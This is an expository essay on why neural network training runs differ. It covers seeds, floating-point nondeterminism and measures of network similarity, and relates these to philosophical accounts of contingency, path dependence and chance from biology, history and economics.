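# Contingency in neural network training: unpredictability, causal dependence and path dependence

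## What a training run is and what fixes its result

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program starts with random weights and changes them a little at a time until the network does well on a collection of examples, such as labeled photographs or text from the web. Two teams that follow the same written instructions will usually get different networks, even though every step is ordinary arithmetic. Researchers who study contingency in training ask which features of a trained network could have come out differently, and what those features depended on. These questions matter to engineers trying to reproduce a result or trace a fault, and to researchers who want to draw conclusions about networks in general from a single trained network.

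A *recipe* is everything except the random seed that a developer specifies about training: the architecture (how many neurons there are and how they connect), the data, the optimizer and the settings. The *seed* is a number that initializes the program's random number generator. A *run* is one execution of a recipe, from initial weights to final weights.

### How gradient descent changes the weights

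Training needs a measure of error, the *loss*. For a network that sorts images into classes, the usual loss on one image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 yields a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 yields about 2.3. The *gradient* of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a short way against its entry:

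$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ steps, $\nabla L$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the *learning rate*, which scales the step. If the gradient's entry for a weight is 2 and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight falls by 0.2.

Calculating the gradient over the whole dataset at every step would take too much computation, so programs estimate it from a *minibatch*, a small sample of the examples, and use a new minibatch at each step. This is called *stochastic gradient descent*. Each estimate is a little off, and the error depends on which examples are in the minibatch.

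Most optimizers also keep buffers of numbers that carry over from one step to the next. An optimizer with momentum stores a running sum of past gradients, $v_t = \beta v_{t-1} + g_t$, and moves the weights along $v_t$ instead of the latest gradient $g_t$. Adam, a very common optimizer, stores one running average of the gradients and another of their squares. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) gives the half-life of such an average as $\log 0.5 / \log \beta$ steps, which is about 7 steps for $\beta = 0.9$ and about 690 for $\beta = 0.999$. If a developer clears the buffers halfway through a run, training continues differently from the same weights. The paper therefore treats the state of a run as the weights, the optimizer's buffers, the position in the data and whatever else the program stores. Given that full state, knowing the run's earlier history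 does not improve a prediction of the next step.

A run is then one map applied over and over. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, write it in a form that comes to

$$\theta_{t} = \mathcal{T}(\theta_{t-1};\ \xi_t), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T$$

where $\xi_t$ gathers every random influence on step $t$: the choice of examples, any random alteration of them, and irregularities in the hardware. (With a stateful optimizer, $\theta$ has to include the buffers.) Once the whole sequence $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_T$ is fixed, the final weights depend on the initial weights alone.

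### What the seed fixes

The random choices come from a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that turns the seed into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed gives the same sequence. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) lists the usual uses of this sequence: setting the initial weights, deciding which examples go into which minibatch, and choosing which neurons to switch off at each step in *dropout*, a technique for reducing overfitting. In image training, the sequence usually also controls *data augmentation*, the random cropping, flipping and recolouring of pictures. The initial weights have to be random because two neurons in a layer that began with identical incoming and outgoing weights would receive identical gradients and stay identical.

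When one seed controls several sources of randomness, two runs with different seeds start from different weights and take the data in a different order, so comparing their results doesn't show which change caused a difference. To separate the effects, an experimenter has to give each source of randomness its own seed.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the order of the training data was set for a language model with 1.6 billion weights. One random number generator chose which source (web pages, code, mathematics and so on) would supply the next document. Another shuffled the chunks of each source, and another shuffled the documents within each chunk. All of them took their starting values from the training seed and a few fixed labels and counters. The resulting stream of text is the same whether one machine reads it or a cluster does, whereas with ordinary data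 loaders the order changes with the number of machines.

A seed alone does not fix a run's random numbers, so runs can differ even before any training arithmetic starts. Donaghy and colleagues note that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA graphics chip (GPU) and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences from the same seed, because each platform has its own random number generator. According to *Reproducibility* (2026), a page in the documentation of the deep learning library PyTorch, identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across versions or platforms. Some researchers have overlooked this. Of 85 language-processing papers that Bethard checked, 24 relied on a single fixed seed, often with the stated aim of making the work replicable.

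### Why the same seed can give different bits

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited count of significant digits, and round after nearly every operation. The grouping of a sum can therefore change its value. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from an AI company, has an example with three numbers:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

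In the left-hand sum, 0.1 is so small next to $10^{20}$ that rounding removes it. Rounding differences inside a neural network are normally tiny by comparison, in the last digits. But training consists of an enormous number of sums, and each step starts from the rounded output of the one before.

A GPU splits a long sum among many cores that work at once. Some programs let each core add its share to the total whenever it finishes, which is called an atomic addition, so the order depends on timing that nobody controls. Computing a language model's output normally involves no atomic additions, and when Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU, it got the same bits every time. The common exception is in training, in the backward pass (the computation of gradients) through attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another. PyTorch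 offers four implementations of attention, and in three of them the backward pass is nondeterministic by default. A setting makes it deterministic but slower.

A training run is harder to repeat exactly on different hardware than on the same machines. Spreading the work over four GPUs instead of two splits the sums at different places, which changes the rounding. Chips from different makers also round intermediate results differently. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, trained a language model with 8 billion weights for 200 steps in a 4-bit number format and rearranged the GPUs every 40 steps. With ordinary arithmetic, the run matched an uninterrupted one-GPU run bit for bit until the first rearrangement, then differed from step 41 onward. The gap in loss reached 4.2 percent on web text. Losses on AMD and NVIDIA chips differed from the first step.

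Developers can remove all of this, but how much that slows training depends on what they want to hold constant. The slowdown is small for repeats on the same equipment. Rhyner and colleagues list an overhead of 2 percent for Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training library. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on the large Chinese language model of that name, describes deterministic training routines and calls their slowdown "minimal". Getting identical bits across GPU arrangements and across both chip makers slows training more. The method of Rhyner and colleagues does this by making the sums exact, so that order no longer matters, and adds between 12 and 61 percent to the time per step at the larger input sizes. Donaghy and colleagues instead fixed the order of every addition for a complete pretraining run of 400 billion tokens (word fragments). Their software ran 5 to 7 times slower than standard PyTorch, but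 it lets anyone replay a step of the run on a home computer and check it against the published record.

These figures use different baselines, so they can't be compared directly, and 200 steps is a short test. Still, they show that hardware nondeterminism is a by-product of optimizing for speed. A developer who accepts slower training can have a run in which the recipe, seed and arithmetic determine every bit of the final weights.

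### Four levels at which two runs can differ

Whether two training runs gave the same result depends on what counts as the result. The strictest choice is the weights themselves. The next strictest is the learned function, meaning the network's answer to each possible input. A much coarser choice is an aggregate score, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test. The result can also mean the internal mechanism by which the network arrives at its answers.

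Two networks with identical weights agree on everything else, and two that compute the same function get the same score. The converse is false in both cases. Suppose two classifiers each get 900 of 1,000 test images right. They may fail on the same 100 images, or on two separate sets of 100, in which case they give different answers on 200 images despite having the same score. Networks can also compute the same function by different mechanisms. To test whether a number is divisible by 6, one network might check for divisibility by 2 and by 3, while another tracks the remainder on division by 6. They would give the same answer for every number, so their answers alone could not distinguish them.

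*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys ways of measuring how similar neural networks are. It distinguishes functional similarity, which concerns outputs, from representational similarity, which concerns activations, the values that a network's neurons take on given inputs. Networks with similar outputs may have quite dissimilar activations. Activations are evidence about a network's mechanism, but describing the mechanism takes more work than comparing activations.

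That different weights can compute the same function is easy to see in a network with one input $x$ and two hidden neurons:

$$f(x) = 2\max(0,\,x) - 3\max(0,\,x-1)$$

The first neuron has input weight 1, offset 0 and output weight 2. The corresponding values for the second are 1, −1 and −3. Swapping the neurons, each with all its weights, changes the list of weights from (1, 0, 2, 1, −1, −3) to (1, −1, −3, 1, 0, 2), a distance of about 7.2, but leaves $f$ unchanged because the order of the two terms makes no difference. This is *permutation symmetry*. A layer with 512 neurons has more than $10^{1000}$ such orderings, all of them equivalent, so raw distance between weights is a poor guide to whether two runs learned different things.

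### Three measures

The *loss barrier* tests whether two networks lie in the same low-lying region of the loss. One draws a straight line between their weights, computes the loss of the intermediate networks, and takes the largest rise above what the endpoints would lead one to expect. In the formula of Kwok and colleagues, for networks $\theta$ and $\theta'$ with loss $\ell$:

$$\max_{0<\alpha<1}\ \ell\big(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta'\big) - \alpha\,\ell(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')$$

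A barrier near zero means that averaging the two networks barely raises the loss. The swapped pair above has a large barrier, even though both networks compute the same function. Suppose the training data is a single example, $x = 1$ with target 2, and the loss is the squared error. Both networks output 2 and have zero loss. The network halfway between them has two identical neurons and outputs −0.5, so the barrier is $2.5^2 = 6.25$. Kwok and colleagues therefore also measure barriers after an algorithm has reordered one network's neurons to match the other's.

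*Prediction disagreement* is the share of inputs on which two networks give different final answers. A classifier's final answer is the class with the highest score. The measure compares the functions the networks compute, so it requires no access to their weights. It ignores confidence, so two networks that give "cat" 51 percent and 99 percent count as agreeing. It covers only the inputs that someone chose to test.

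For activations the usual measure is *centered kernel alignment* (CKA). One feeds the same inputs to both networks and records a layer of each as a table, $X$ and $Y$, with a row per input and a column per neuron, shifted so that every column averages zero. From each table one computes how similar the network's internal responses are for every pair of inputs. Linear CKA, as *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) describes it, is the cosine similarity between these two sets of pairwise similarities:

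$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert}$$

The double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA scores range from 0 to 1, and according to the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), they do not change when the activations are rotated, reflected, or all rescaled by one factor. Reordering neurons is a special case of these changes, so the swapped pair has a CKA of 1 on any varied set of inputs. The pair also has a prediction disagreement of zero and a barrier of 6.25, so a high CKA does not rule out a barrier between two networks. A low CKA is not enough to show that two networks represent inputs differently, because *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that irrelevant noise in one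 of two otherwise identical sets of activations can greatly lower the score.

All three measures compare two finished runs, but each run had only one possible result given its recipe, its seed and the order of every addition. Anyone who repeats the computation with all of these unchanged will get the same weights at every step. In what sense, then, could the result have been different?

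## Three meanings of contingency in the philosophy of history and biology

Philosophers of history and biology have long argued over a similar question. A war or a species has causes, which someone with enough information could trace, yet it seems to make sense to say that the war might not have broken out or the species might never have evolved. Writers call such outcomes *contingent*, but they have meant several things by the word.

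### Gould's two replays

Much of the modern discussion goes back to *Wonderful Life*, a 1989 book by the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould about the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed with animals from the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago. Many of these animals had body plans unlike anything alive today, and only a few of the lineages survived. Gould compared their survival to a lottery among forms that were about equally well adapted. One of the survivors was *Pikaia*, which he took to be the ancestor of all modern vertebrates, so if it had died out, there might be no fish, birds or people.

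Gould imagined rewinding the "tape of life" to some point in the past, erasing everything since, and letting it play again. He expected a very different history. The fossil evidence for this has weakened. Wong's *Evolutionary Contingency as Non-Trivial Objective Probability* mentions later finds that suggest less variety in the Cambrian than Gould saw, and adds that Gould never explicitly justified treating survival as a lottery. But the thought experiment makes sense whatever the fossils show, and philosophers have kept using it.

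Gould's thought experiment of replaying the tape of life is two experiments. Sometimes he restarted the tape "from an identical starting point". Elsewhere he changed an early event first, and claimed that altering it "ever so slightly" would send evolution on a radically different course. Different histories from identical starts would show that the starting point did not determine the outcome, whereas a different history after an altered start shows only that the outcome depended on the alteration.

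### Necessary and insufficient causes

In a 2006 article, *Replaying Life's Tape*, the philosopher John Beatty distinguished two senses of contingency. In the *unpredictability* sense, an outcome is contingent when the prior states were insufficient to bring it about. In the *causal-dependence* sense, it is contingent when some prior state was necessary for it, so that a different past would have led to a different result. The senses are compatible, and Beatty observes that philosophers of history often combine them, treating earlier states as necessary for an outcome but not sufficient for it.

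An outcome can have causes and still lack causal dependence in this sense. Beatty's example is a marble at the bottom of a bowl. It would have rolled to the same spot from anywhere inside the rim, so its position "carries no trace of its past". Gould thought that evolution was different. Whales and fish both lack legs, which swimming animals can easily do without. But whales descend from four-legged animals and still have a rudimentary pelvis that natural selection has not completely erased, so an observer can learn something about their past from their skeletons, unlike the marble's past from its position.

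An outcome can be contingent in one of these senses without being contingent in the other. If a fair coin toss at the very end of a process decides the result, earlier events neither settle the outcome nor make any difference to it. Now consider marbles rolling down separate grooves, each with its own endpoint. Where a marble ends up depends entirely on the groove it started in, but each groove has only one possible result.

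Beatty argues that the sources of the two kinds of contingency have opposing effects. Random mutations, and the order in which they happen, make the future less predictable from the past, because the same ancestral population could lead to several different descendants. Inherited constraints on the variation available to natural selection, like the whale's legged ancestry, make the future depend on the past. In a footnote, Beatty allows that mutations can have both effects, because once two populations have acquired different mutations, those mutations are part of the past on which their later evolution depends.

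Biologists have sometimes slid from one sense to the other. Jonathan Losos and colleagues studied *Anolis* lizards on four Caribbean islands, where the same types turn up over and over in different species, such as a short-legged lizard that lives on twigs and a longer-legged one that lives on tree trunks and the ground. Their paper introduced contingency as the theory that unique past events have a large influence on later evolution. It then gave as a corollary that repeated occurrences of an evolutionary event would turn out very differently. As Beatty points out, this does not follow if the repetitions start from identical conditions. A process can depend heavily on its starting point and still give the same result every time from the same start. (Losos told Beatty that he had meant different starts.)

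### Insufficient causes in a deterministic world

The unpredictability sense seems to conflict with determinism. If the complete state of the world at one time fixes all later states, identical starts cannot lead to different ends. Beatty answered in 2006 that he did not mean "any mysterious sort of indeterminism". His starting point was an ancestral population in a certain environment, and a description of those does not specify which mutations will happen.

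Another philosopher of biology, Derek Turner, objects to the name "unpredictability" because what people can predict depends on what they know, whereas the claim is meant to be about evolution. He prefers "causal insufficiency". In *Gouldian Arguments & the Sources of Contingency*, McConwell and Currie report his objection but are less troubled by the old term, which they also take to mean causal insufficiency. Turner's distinction is useful even to those who keep Beatty's word, because the start of a process may settle an outcome that nobody can calculate in advance. Such an outcome is unpredictable in the everyday sense but not in Beatty's.

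Causes can be insufficient for their outcomes even when a process is deterministic. For example, imagine that four exact starting states, 1 to 4, lead respectively to four exact outcomes, *a* to *d*. If states 1 and 2 are both described as "start A", then start A sometimes leads to *a* and sometimes to *b*, so it is insufficient for either. If the starting states are instead described exactly, but *a* and *b* count as the same outcome, it no longer matters whether the process began in state 1 or state 2. Desmond (2017), in *Symmetry breaking and the emergence of path-dependence*, proves that in deterministic one-to-one processes, a coarser description of the start makes the paths diverge more, and a coarser description of the outcome makes them converge more.

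Anyone who calls an outcome contingent in the unpredictability sense therefore has to say what the stated conditions include. (A training recipe, which leaves out the seed, is a coarse description of a start.)

Beatty has since tied contingency more closely to chance. In a blog post also titled *Replaying Life's Tape*, Beatty complains that the altered replay doesn't explain where the small difference came from, which is the most interesting part. Someone has to reach into the past and make the change, and in a deterministic world that takes a miracle. Removing *Pikaia* by hand would show only how much its survival mattered. To find out whether it survived by luck, one should rewind to a time before the extinctions, with all the animals in place, and let the tape run.

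Beatty and two co-authors go further, writing that "history only really matters in an indeterministic world". Ereshefsky and Turner reject this in *Historicity and explanation*. A fair coin lands heads half the time even if physical causes determine each toss, and people who do not know those causes can still want an account of how things came about. The four-state example supports them, since it combines insufficient causes with strict determinism. It remains open whether probabilities in such a world are objective or only reflect the coarse description, a problem that Wong deliberately sets aside.

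### Sensitivity to small causes

Gould's words "ever so slightly" describe a stronger property than causal dependence. This property is *sensitivity to initial conditions*, in which a minor change at the start is enough to change the outcome drastically. Causal dependence does not require this. Whales would have been different if their ancestors had never had legs, but that is a large difference in the ancestors. Ereshefsky (2014) gives a clearer example in *Species, Historicity, and Path Dependency*. The probability that someone exposed to radiation at Chernobyl would die of it depended largely on the dose. The outcome depends on the dose even if a tiny change in the dose makes only a tiny change in the risk.

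The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem proposed in *Historical contingency* (1997) that a historical outcome is more contingent the more sensitive it is to initial conditions, and more necessary the less sensitive it is. One advantage of this proposal is that it distinguishes necessity from causation and contingency from chance. A war whose causes made it certain could still be contingent, because a small change would have prevented it. Another war might be more necessary, because it would have broken out whatever any individual minister did. Both wars have causes, but preventing the second would have taken a larger change. Wong lists Kim Sterelny and Russell Powell among the philosophers of biology who also understand contingency as sensitivity.

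Its supporters measure sensitivity in different ways. According to Wong, Ben-Menahem and Powell consider only how small a change at the start can change the outcome. A 2018 paper by Lewis also takes into account how widely the outcomes spread, so that contingency is strong when a small region of starting conditions leads to a large region of outcomes. In a bowl with two wells and a ridge between them, moving a marble's starting point by a millimeter near the ridge can change which well it rolls into. For Ben-Menahem and Powell that is enough for high sensitivity, while on Lewis's measure it also matters how far apart the wells are. On either measure, sensitivity depends on where the marble starts, because a millimeter makes no difference halfway up the side.

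### Path dependence

Economists developed another idea to explain how a technology can become standard without being the best. Paul David's example was the QWERTY keyboard. Brian Arthur studied *increasing returns*, where each person who adopts a technology makes it more attractive to the next. In such cases, a few early chance events may lead a whole market to adopt one technology, and the market may never switch.

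David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, defines a path-dependent process as a random process whose long-run distribution of outcomes depends on its history. An *ergodic* process, by contrast, has the same long-run distribution whatever happened early on. The simplest example of a path-dependent process has two *absorbing states*, which it can enter but never leave. If the process starts between them, it will end up in one or the other, and chance events along the way determine which.

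In path dependence, early random events change the probabilities of later ones. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, gives the example of common law, where courts usually follow precedent but sometimes overturn it, so early decisions influence later ones without determining them. Critics equated path dependence with chaos, in which a deterministic rule produces very different outcomes from slightly different starting points, as when a butterfly's wings cause a hurricane. David calls this view incorrect, and Page lists a similar confusion among the common misunderstandings of path dependence.

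Page also points out that earlier events can matter without their *order* mattering. The standard illustration is the Polya urn, which starts with one maroon ball and one brown. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same color, and repeats this many times. The proportions eventually settle down, at 80 percent maroon in one run, say, and 63 percent in another, and the early draws have a lasting effect on where they settle. Yet the order of the draws is irrelevant. The probability of drawing three maroon balls and then a brown one is

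$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac23\times\tfrac34\times\tfrac15=\tfrac1{20}$$

and the probability of drawing the brown one first and then three maroon is

$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac13\times\tfrac24\times\tfrac35=\tfrac1{20}$$

Both sequences leave four maroon balls and two brown, so the next ball is maroon with probability 2/3. Page calls this "phat" dependence (an anagram of "path") and reserves "path dependence" for processes in which the order can matter.

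A small change to the rules makes the order matter. Suppose the first draw adds ten balls and every later draw adds one. If the first draw is maroon and the second is brown, the urn then holds eleven maroon balls and two brown, so the next ball is maroon with probability 11/13. If brown comes first and maroon second, that probability is 2/13.

Page also distinguishes between history affecting the next outcome and history affecting the long run. If each draw from the urn instead adds a ball of the *opposite* color, the next draw still depends on the earlier ones, but the proportions always return to half and half. Page suggests that the settlement of the American West may have been like this. Gold strikes affected which regions filled up first, though people would probably have reached California without them. Showing that one period depended on the one before is therefore not enough to show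 that history changed the long-run outcome. By a standard theorem about random processes, a process has only one long-run distribution if it has finitely many states, fixed probabilities of moving between them, and some route from every state to every other. History can have a lasting effect only if at least one of these conditions fails.

David and Page would classify some processes differently. For David, the process with two absorbing states is path dependent, but Page would call it "state-dependent" because the past affects what comes next only through the present state. Its long-run outcome still depends on history. Under a broader definition, a process is path dependent if the probabilities of its possible outcomes depend on which events came earlier, or on their order, even when all later conditions are the same.

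### Desjardins's branching tree

In *Historicity in biology* (2009), the philosopher Eric Cyr Desjardins brought path dependence into the philosophy of biology. He starts from the idea that historical processes retain information from the past. Ereshefsky and Turner quote three conditions from a later paper of his: there were several possible past states, there are several possible outcomes, and the probability of an outcome depends on which past occurred.

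Desjardins draws such processes as branching trees with a probability on each branch. Suppose that event A or event B happens first, each with probability 0.5. After A, outcome X has a probability of 0.8 and outcome Y of 0.2, and after B it is the other way round. At the outset the probability of X is

$$0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2=0.5$$

but as soon as the first event has happened, it is either 0.8 or 0.2. This tree is path dependent. Wong describes one that isn't. There the first event goes one way with probability 0.8 and the other way with 0.2, and after either of them the two outcomes have a probability of 0.5 each. Most histories that end in X will have passed through the likelier first event, but that event did nothing to make X more probable.

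In both trees, X has a probability of 0.5 at the outset, so replaying history from the beginning and counting the outcomes would not distinguish them. Telling them apart requires looking separately at what follows each first event, or restarting history from just after it.

Desmond measures the degree of path dependence by *mutual information*, which is the amount that knowing an earlier state $s$ tells one, on average, about the outcome $o$:

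$$I=\sum_s P(s)\sum_o P(o\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{P(o\mid s)}{P(o)}$$

This is about 0.28 bits for the path-dependent tree and zero for the other. The maximum is 1 bit, which would mean the first event fully determined the outcome.

Ereshefsky holds that path dependence differs from dependence on initial conditions because the outcome also depends on the events along the way and their order. He cites a laboratory experiment in which twelve populations of bacteria began genetically identical in identical environments. Only one evolved the ability to feed on citrate, apparently because it had acquired certain mutations in a certain order. Ereshefsky and Turner later argued that only path dependence deserves to be called historical. If dependence on an initial condition were enough, every explanation that combines a starting point with a law of nature would count as historical, including a physicist's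 calculation of where a ball will land.

### Contingent and yet inevitable

Wong's main criticism is that an outcome can satisfy several of these definitions and still have been practically certain to happen. He adapts an analogy of Elliott Sober's. In the bowl with two wells, a marble ends up on the side where it is released, which Wong counts as some sensitivity to initial conditions. But if the person releasing the marble is right-handed and nearly always lets go on the right, the marble will nearly always end up in the right-hand well.

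Wong concludes that an outcome's *counterfactual robustness*, the extent to which it would survive changes in earlier conditions, should be assessed separately from *trajectory propensity*, the probability that a particular course of events happens. In the bowl example, robustness depends on the shape of the bowl and propensity depends on the hand. If an event has a probability of 0.4, leads to a second event with probability 0.3, and the second leads to the outcome with probability 0.6, that course of events has a probability of 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.072. Other routes to the same outcome add to its total probability, so a robust outcome can be likely even when each route to it is unlikely.

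Wong argues that the distinction holds even if one includes the person's handedness in the description of the system, because whatever one counts as the initial conditions will have some probability of its own, and within any given model the facts about the bowl remain distinct from the facts about the hand. That seems right, though where the line falls depends on the model.

Wong makes the same criticism of the economists' concept of path dependence. In his example, early events change the probabilities of intermediate events, but every branch leads to the same end. The criticism is weak against David, whose 2000 definition refers to the *asymptotic* (long-run) distribution and who explicitly classes processes that must converge to a single stable equilibrium as path independent. Wong quotes the definition from a 2001 paper, with an ellipsis where "asymptotic" would appear, and admits he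 is unsure whether David meant to require several possible outcomes. The criticism does apply to anyone who infers a lasting effect from a temporary one, the mistake Page warned against.

Other philosophers have amended their accounts to deal with the problem. Powell and Carlos Mariscal added a requirement that the initial conditions be improbable. Beatty and Carrera suggested combining causal dependence with unpredictable *earlier* events. Desjardins's account already requires more than one possible outcome. Wong proposes defining contingency as a probability, so that an outcome is contingent, within a specified range of scenarios, to the extent that its probability lies between 0 and 1.

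Wong calls this the *modal range*, and the choice of range can greatly change the answer. If the range is all releases by one right-handed person, the marble is nearly certain to end up in the right-hand well. If it is all releases by everyone in a crowd, that outcome is less likely, and if it is every point on the rim, weighted equally, the marble ends up there half of the time. None of these figures is the true contingency of the outcome, and people who quote different ones may still agree about how the bowl behaves.

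Wong's criticism shows that causal dependence and sensitivity do not establish that things could easily have gone otherwise. They still matter, because a person who wants the marble in the left-hand well needs to know about the bowl, even though a person betting on the next marble needs to know about the hand. Not everyone agrees that contingency is mainly about alternatives. The essay *Spare thoughts on contingency* holds that the word also draws attention to the sequence of unique events that an outcome required.

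### What makes an outcome contingent

McConwell and Currie object that most philosophers describe the pattern of possible outcomes and leave out the process responsible for it. Gould appealed to contingency to argue that natural selection within populations cannot explain the large-scale history of life. But natural selection can itself make outcomes contingent. Our ancestors' three-color vision could spread by selection only because offspring inherited it, which is a case of causal dependence. It also counts as an adaptation for finding fruit only if it spread after those ancestors had started eating fruit, so the order of events mattered as well. Gould's argument therefore also needs the premise that the contingency comes from something other than selection.

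On their view, a claim of contingency should name both the pattern that could have been different and the process that made it so. They apply this to Beatty and Turner. Beatty, following Gould, treated mutation as a source of contingency and left out drift, the random change in how common a gene is. Turner focused on the chance survival and extinction of whole lineages. Beatty and Turner disagree only if they mean the same pattern, in which case we would need observations to determine how much each process contributes to it.

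Whether evolution seems to repeat itself also depends on how finely one describes the pattern. Some primates and some marsupials evolved three-color vision separately. They share the same number of pigments but may differ in every more specific respect. At least some of the marsupials seem to use a different range of pigments, and the quokka, a small wallaby, has no known fruit-eating ancestors.

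### A replay for each sense

Testing each sense of contingency would require a different way of replaying history. Wong notes that replays from identical conditions reveal only how probable different courses of events are, and that testing robustness requires changing the history. Path dependence is the hardest to test because it is a claim about probabilities, so each history must be replayed more than once. The later conditions must also be the same in every replay.

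| Sense of contingency | Claim | Replay that would test it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability (Turner's "causal insufficiency") | The stated starting conditions do not settle the outcome | Restart many times from the same stated conditions and let everything else vary | The same outcome every time |
| Causal dependence | A different earlier condition would have led to a different outcome | Change one earlier condition and hold everything else fixed | The same outcome despite the change |
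| Sensitivity | A very small earlier difference produces a large difference in the outcome | Make a very small change, hold everything else fixed, and measure how far the outcomes differ | Outcomes that stay close together |
| Path dependence, through which events occurred | Earlier events change the probabilities of the outcomes | Create two different early histories, give both the same later conditions, and replay each many times | The same distribution of outcomes from both histories |
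| Path dependence, through order | The order of the same events changes the probabilities of the outcomes | Run the same events in two orders, give both the same later conditions, and replay each many times | The same distribution of outcomes from both orders |

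## How a deterministic training run can still be contingent

Suppose a developer trains a network with seed 7 on deterministic software, and the network ends up with some property Y of its weights, learned function, score or internal mechanism. Every repeat with that seed will also produce Y, so relative to this full description of the starting conditions, Y is not contingent in Beatty's unpredictability sense.

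The recipe alone is compatible with a huge number of runs, since a 32-bit seed can take 4,294,967,296 values, and some of these runs may end in Y while others do not. Hardware nondeterminism can add more variation, but contingency in the sense of unpredictability doesn't require it. An outcome can therefore be determined by the full description of a run and still be contingent given only the recipe.

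A probability is harder to interpret at the coarser level. If someone reports that a recipe produces Y 60 percent of the time, that figure could be a fact about the recipe, or it could only measure what the speaker doesn't know about the seed.

### Chance at a coarser level

List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent Chance*, argue that a process can be deterministic at one level of description and have real chances at another. They treat a history as a sequence of states, and call it deterministic if every initial stretch of it has only one possible continuation. When the states are grouped into coarser ones, two histories that were different all along can look the same for a while and then diverge, so the same initial stretch has more than one possible continuation at the coarser level.

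Their example is a number $s$ between 0 and 1 that changes at each step by a fixed rule:

$$f(s)=\begin{cases}2s & \text{if } s\le \tfrac12\\ 2-2s & \text{if } s>\tfrac12\end{cases}$$

Starting from 1/7, the rule gives 2/7, 4/7, 6/7, then 2/7 again. Suppose an observer records only whether each number is in the lower half (A) or the upper half (B). Here the record begins A, A, B, B, A, B. Each starting number has exactly one future, but every possible sequence of As and Bs is the record of some starting number. The numbers that share the same first $t$ letters fill an interval of length $1/2^t$. Half of that interval leads to A next and half to B, so the record behaves like a series of fair coin tosses. A finer record, with any finite number of intervals, still doesn't settle which interval comes next.

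Karl Popper and David Lewis held that probabilities in a deterministic world express only incomplete information, and Jonathan Schaffer has defended the same view more recently. Someone who knew the exact starting number would give every later letter a probability of 0 or 1, so on this view the probability of one-half reflects only the observer's ignorance. List and Pivato reply that this objection mixes the exact and coarse levels of description. They define the chances of A and B only for coarse events and coarse histories, which do not include the exact starting number.

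They propose instead that a probability is purely a matter of ignorance if it would become 0 or 1 once someone knew the complete past *at that level*. Before a gambler throws two dice, the probability of a pair of ones is 1/36, even for someone who knows the complete past of the dice at the level of ordinary objects. If a barrier hides the dice after the throw, an onlooker's 1/36 is only ignorance, because the result is already part of the past. Similarly, a 60 percent probability of Y before a run is a chance at the level of the recipe. Once the run has finished, the 60 percent is only ignorance, because nobody has examined the network yet.

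The reply is less persuasive for neural networks than for dice. Nobody can measure a die's motion exactly, but a seed is a number in a settings file, and anyone who has it can rerun the program and see the result. List and Pivato also acknowledge that coarse events correspond to sets of fine-grained histories, so a critic can translate between the levels and point out that a person who knew the seed would be foolish to bet at 60 percent. They answer that they claim chance only relative to a level, and that people's reasons for using that level, even if they come down to limited knowledge, don't change what is true at that level. This modest claim seems defensible, since a definite share of the 4,294,967,296 seeds leads to Y regardless of what anyone knows.

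To turn a share of seeds into a probability, one also has to say how people choose seeds. As Franklin (2025), in *(Some) Weather Probabilities are Ontic and Objective*, points out, a single exact input can have only one outcome, so any statistics must come from a spread of inputs. In the weather, Franklin finds this spread in outside disturbances and quantum effects. The dynamics then turn almost any smooth spread of starting points into the same statistics, so observers who know different things about the start should still agree on the probabilities. That is Franklin's reason for calling them objective. (Wayne Myrvold, who analyzed such mechanisms earlier, prefers "epistemic chances", because the initial spread may represent ignorance.)

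The pseudorandom generator plays a similar role in training. A good generator turns neighboring seeds into unrelated sequences, so a developer who uses seeds 1 to 1,000 should get Y about as often as one who uses a thousand people's birthdays.

### What chaos adds

Chaos, on the usual definition, is deterministic motion that stays bounded while nearby starting points separate exponentially fast on average. Werndl (2009) argues in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?* that this exponential separation is not what makes chaotic processes distinctively unpredictable. A rule that doubles a number at each step also doubles every error but isn't chaotic, and anyone who knows the starting number to within 1 percent knows every later one to within 1 percent. Errors in a chaotic process can even shrink for a while, as they do in some regions of the Lorenz equations, a simplified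 weather model and a standard example of chaos.

Werndl proposes to define chaos by *mixing*. In a mixing process, any region of starting points eventually spreads evenly through the whole space of possible states, like a drop of ink in a glass of water. For any present event $B$, and any event $A$ of nonzero probability that happened $n$ steps ago,

$$P(B \mid A \text{ happened } n \text{ steps ago}) \to P(B) \quad\text{as } n\to\infty$$

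On this account, chaos also makes events far enough in the past practically irrelevant to the probability of present ones. List and Pivato's rule has this property. If someone divides the range from 0 to 1 into 1,024 equal intervals and learns which one contains the starting number, they can work out the first ten letters of the record with certainty but learn nothing about the eleventh.

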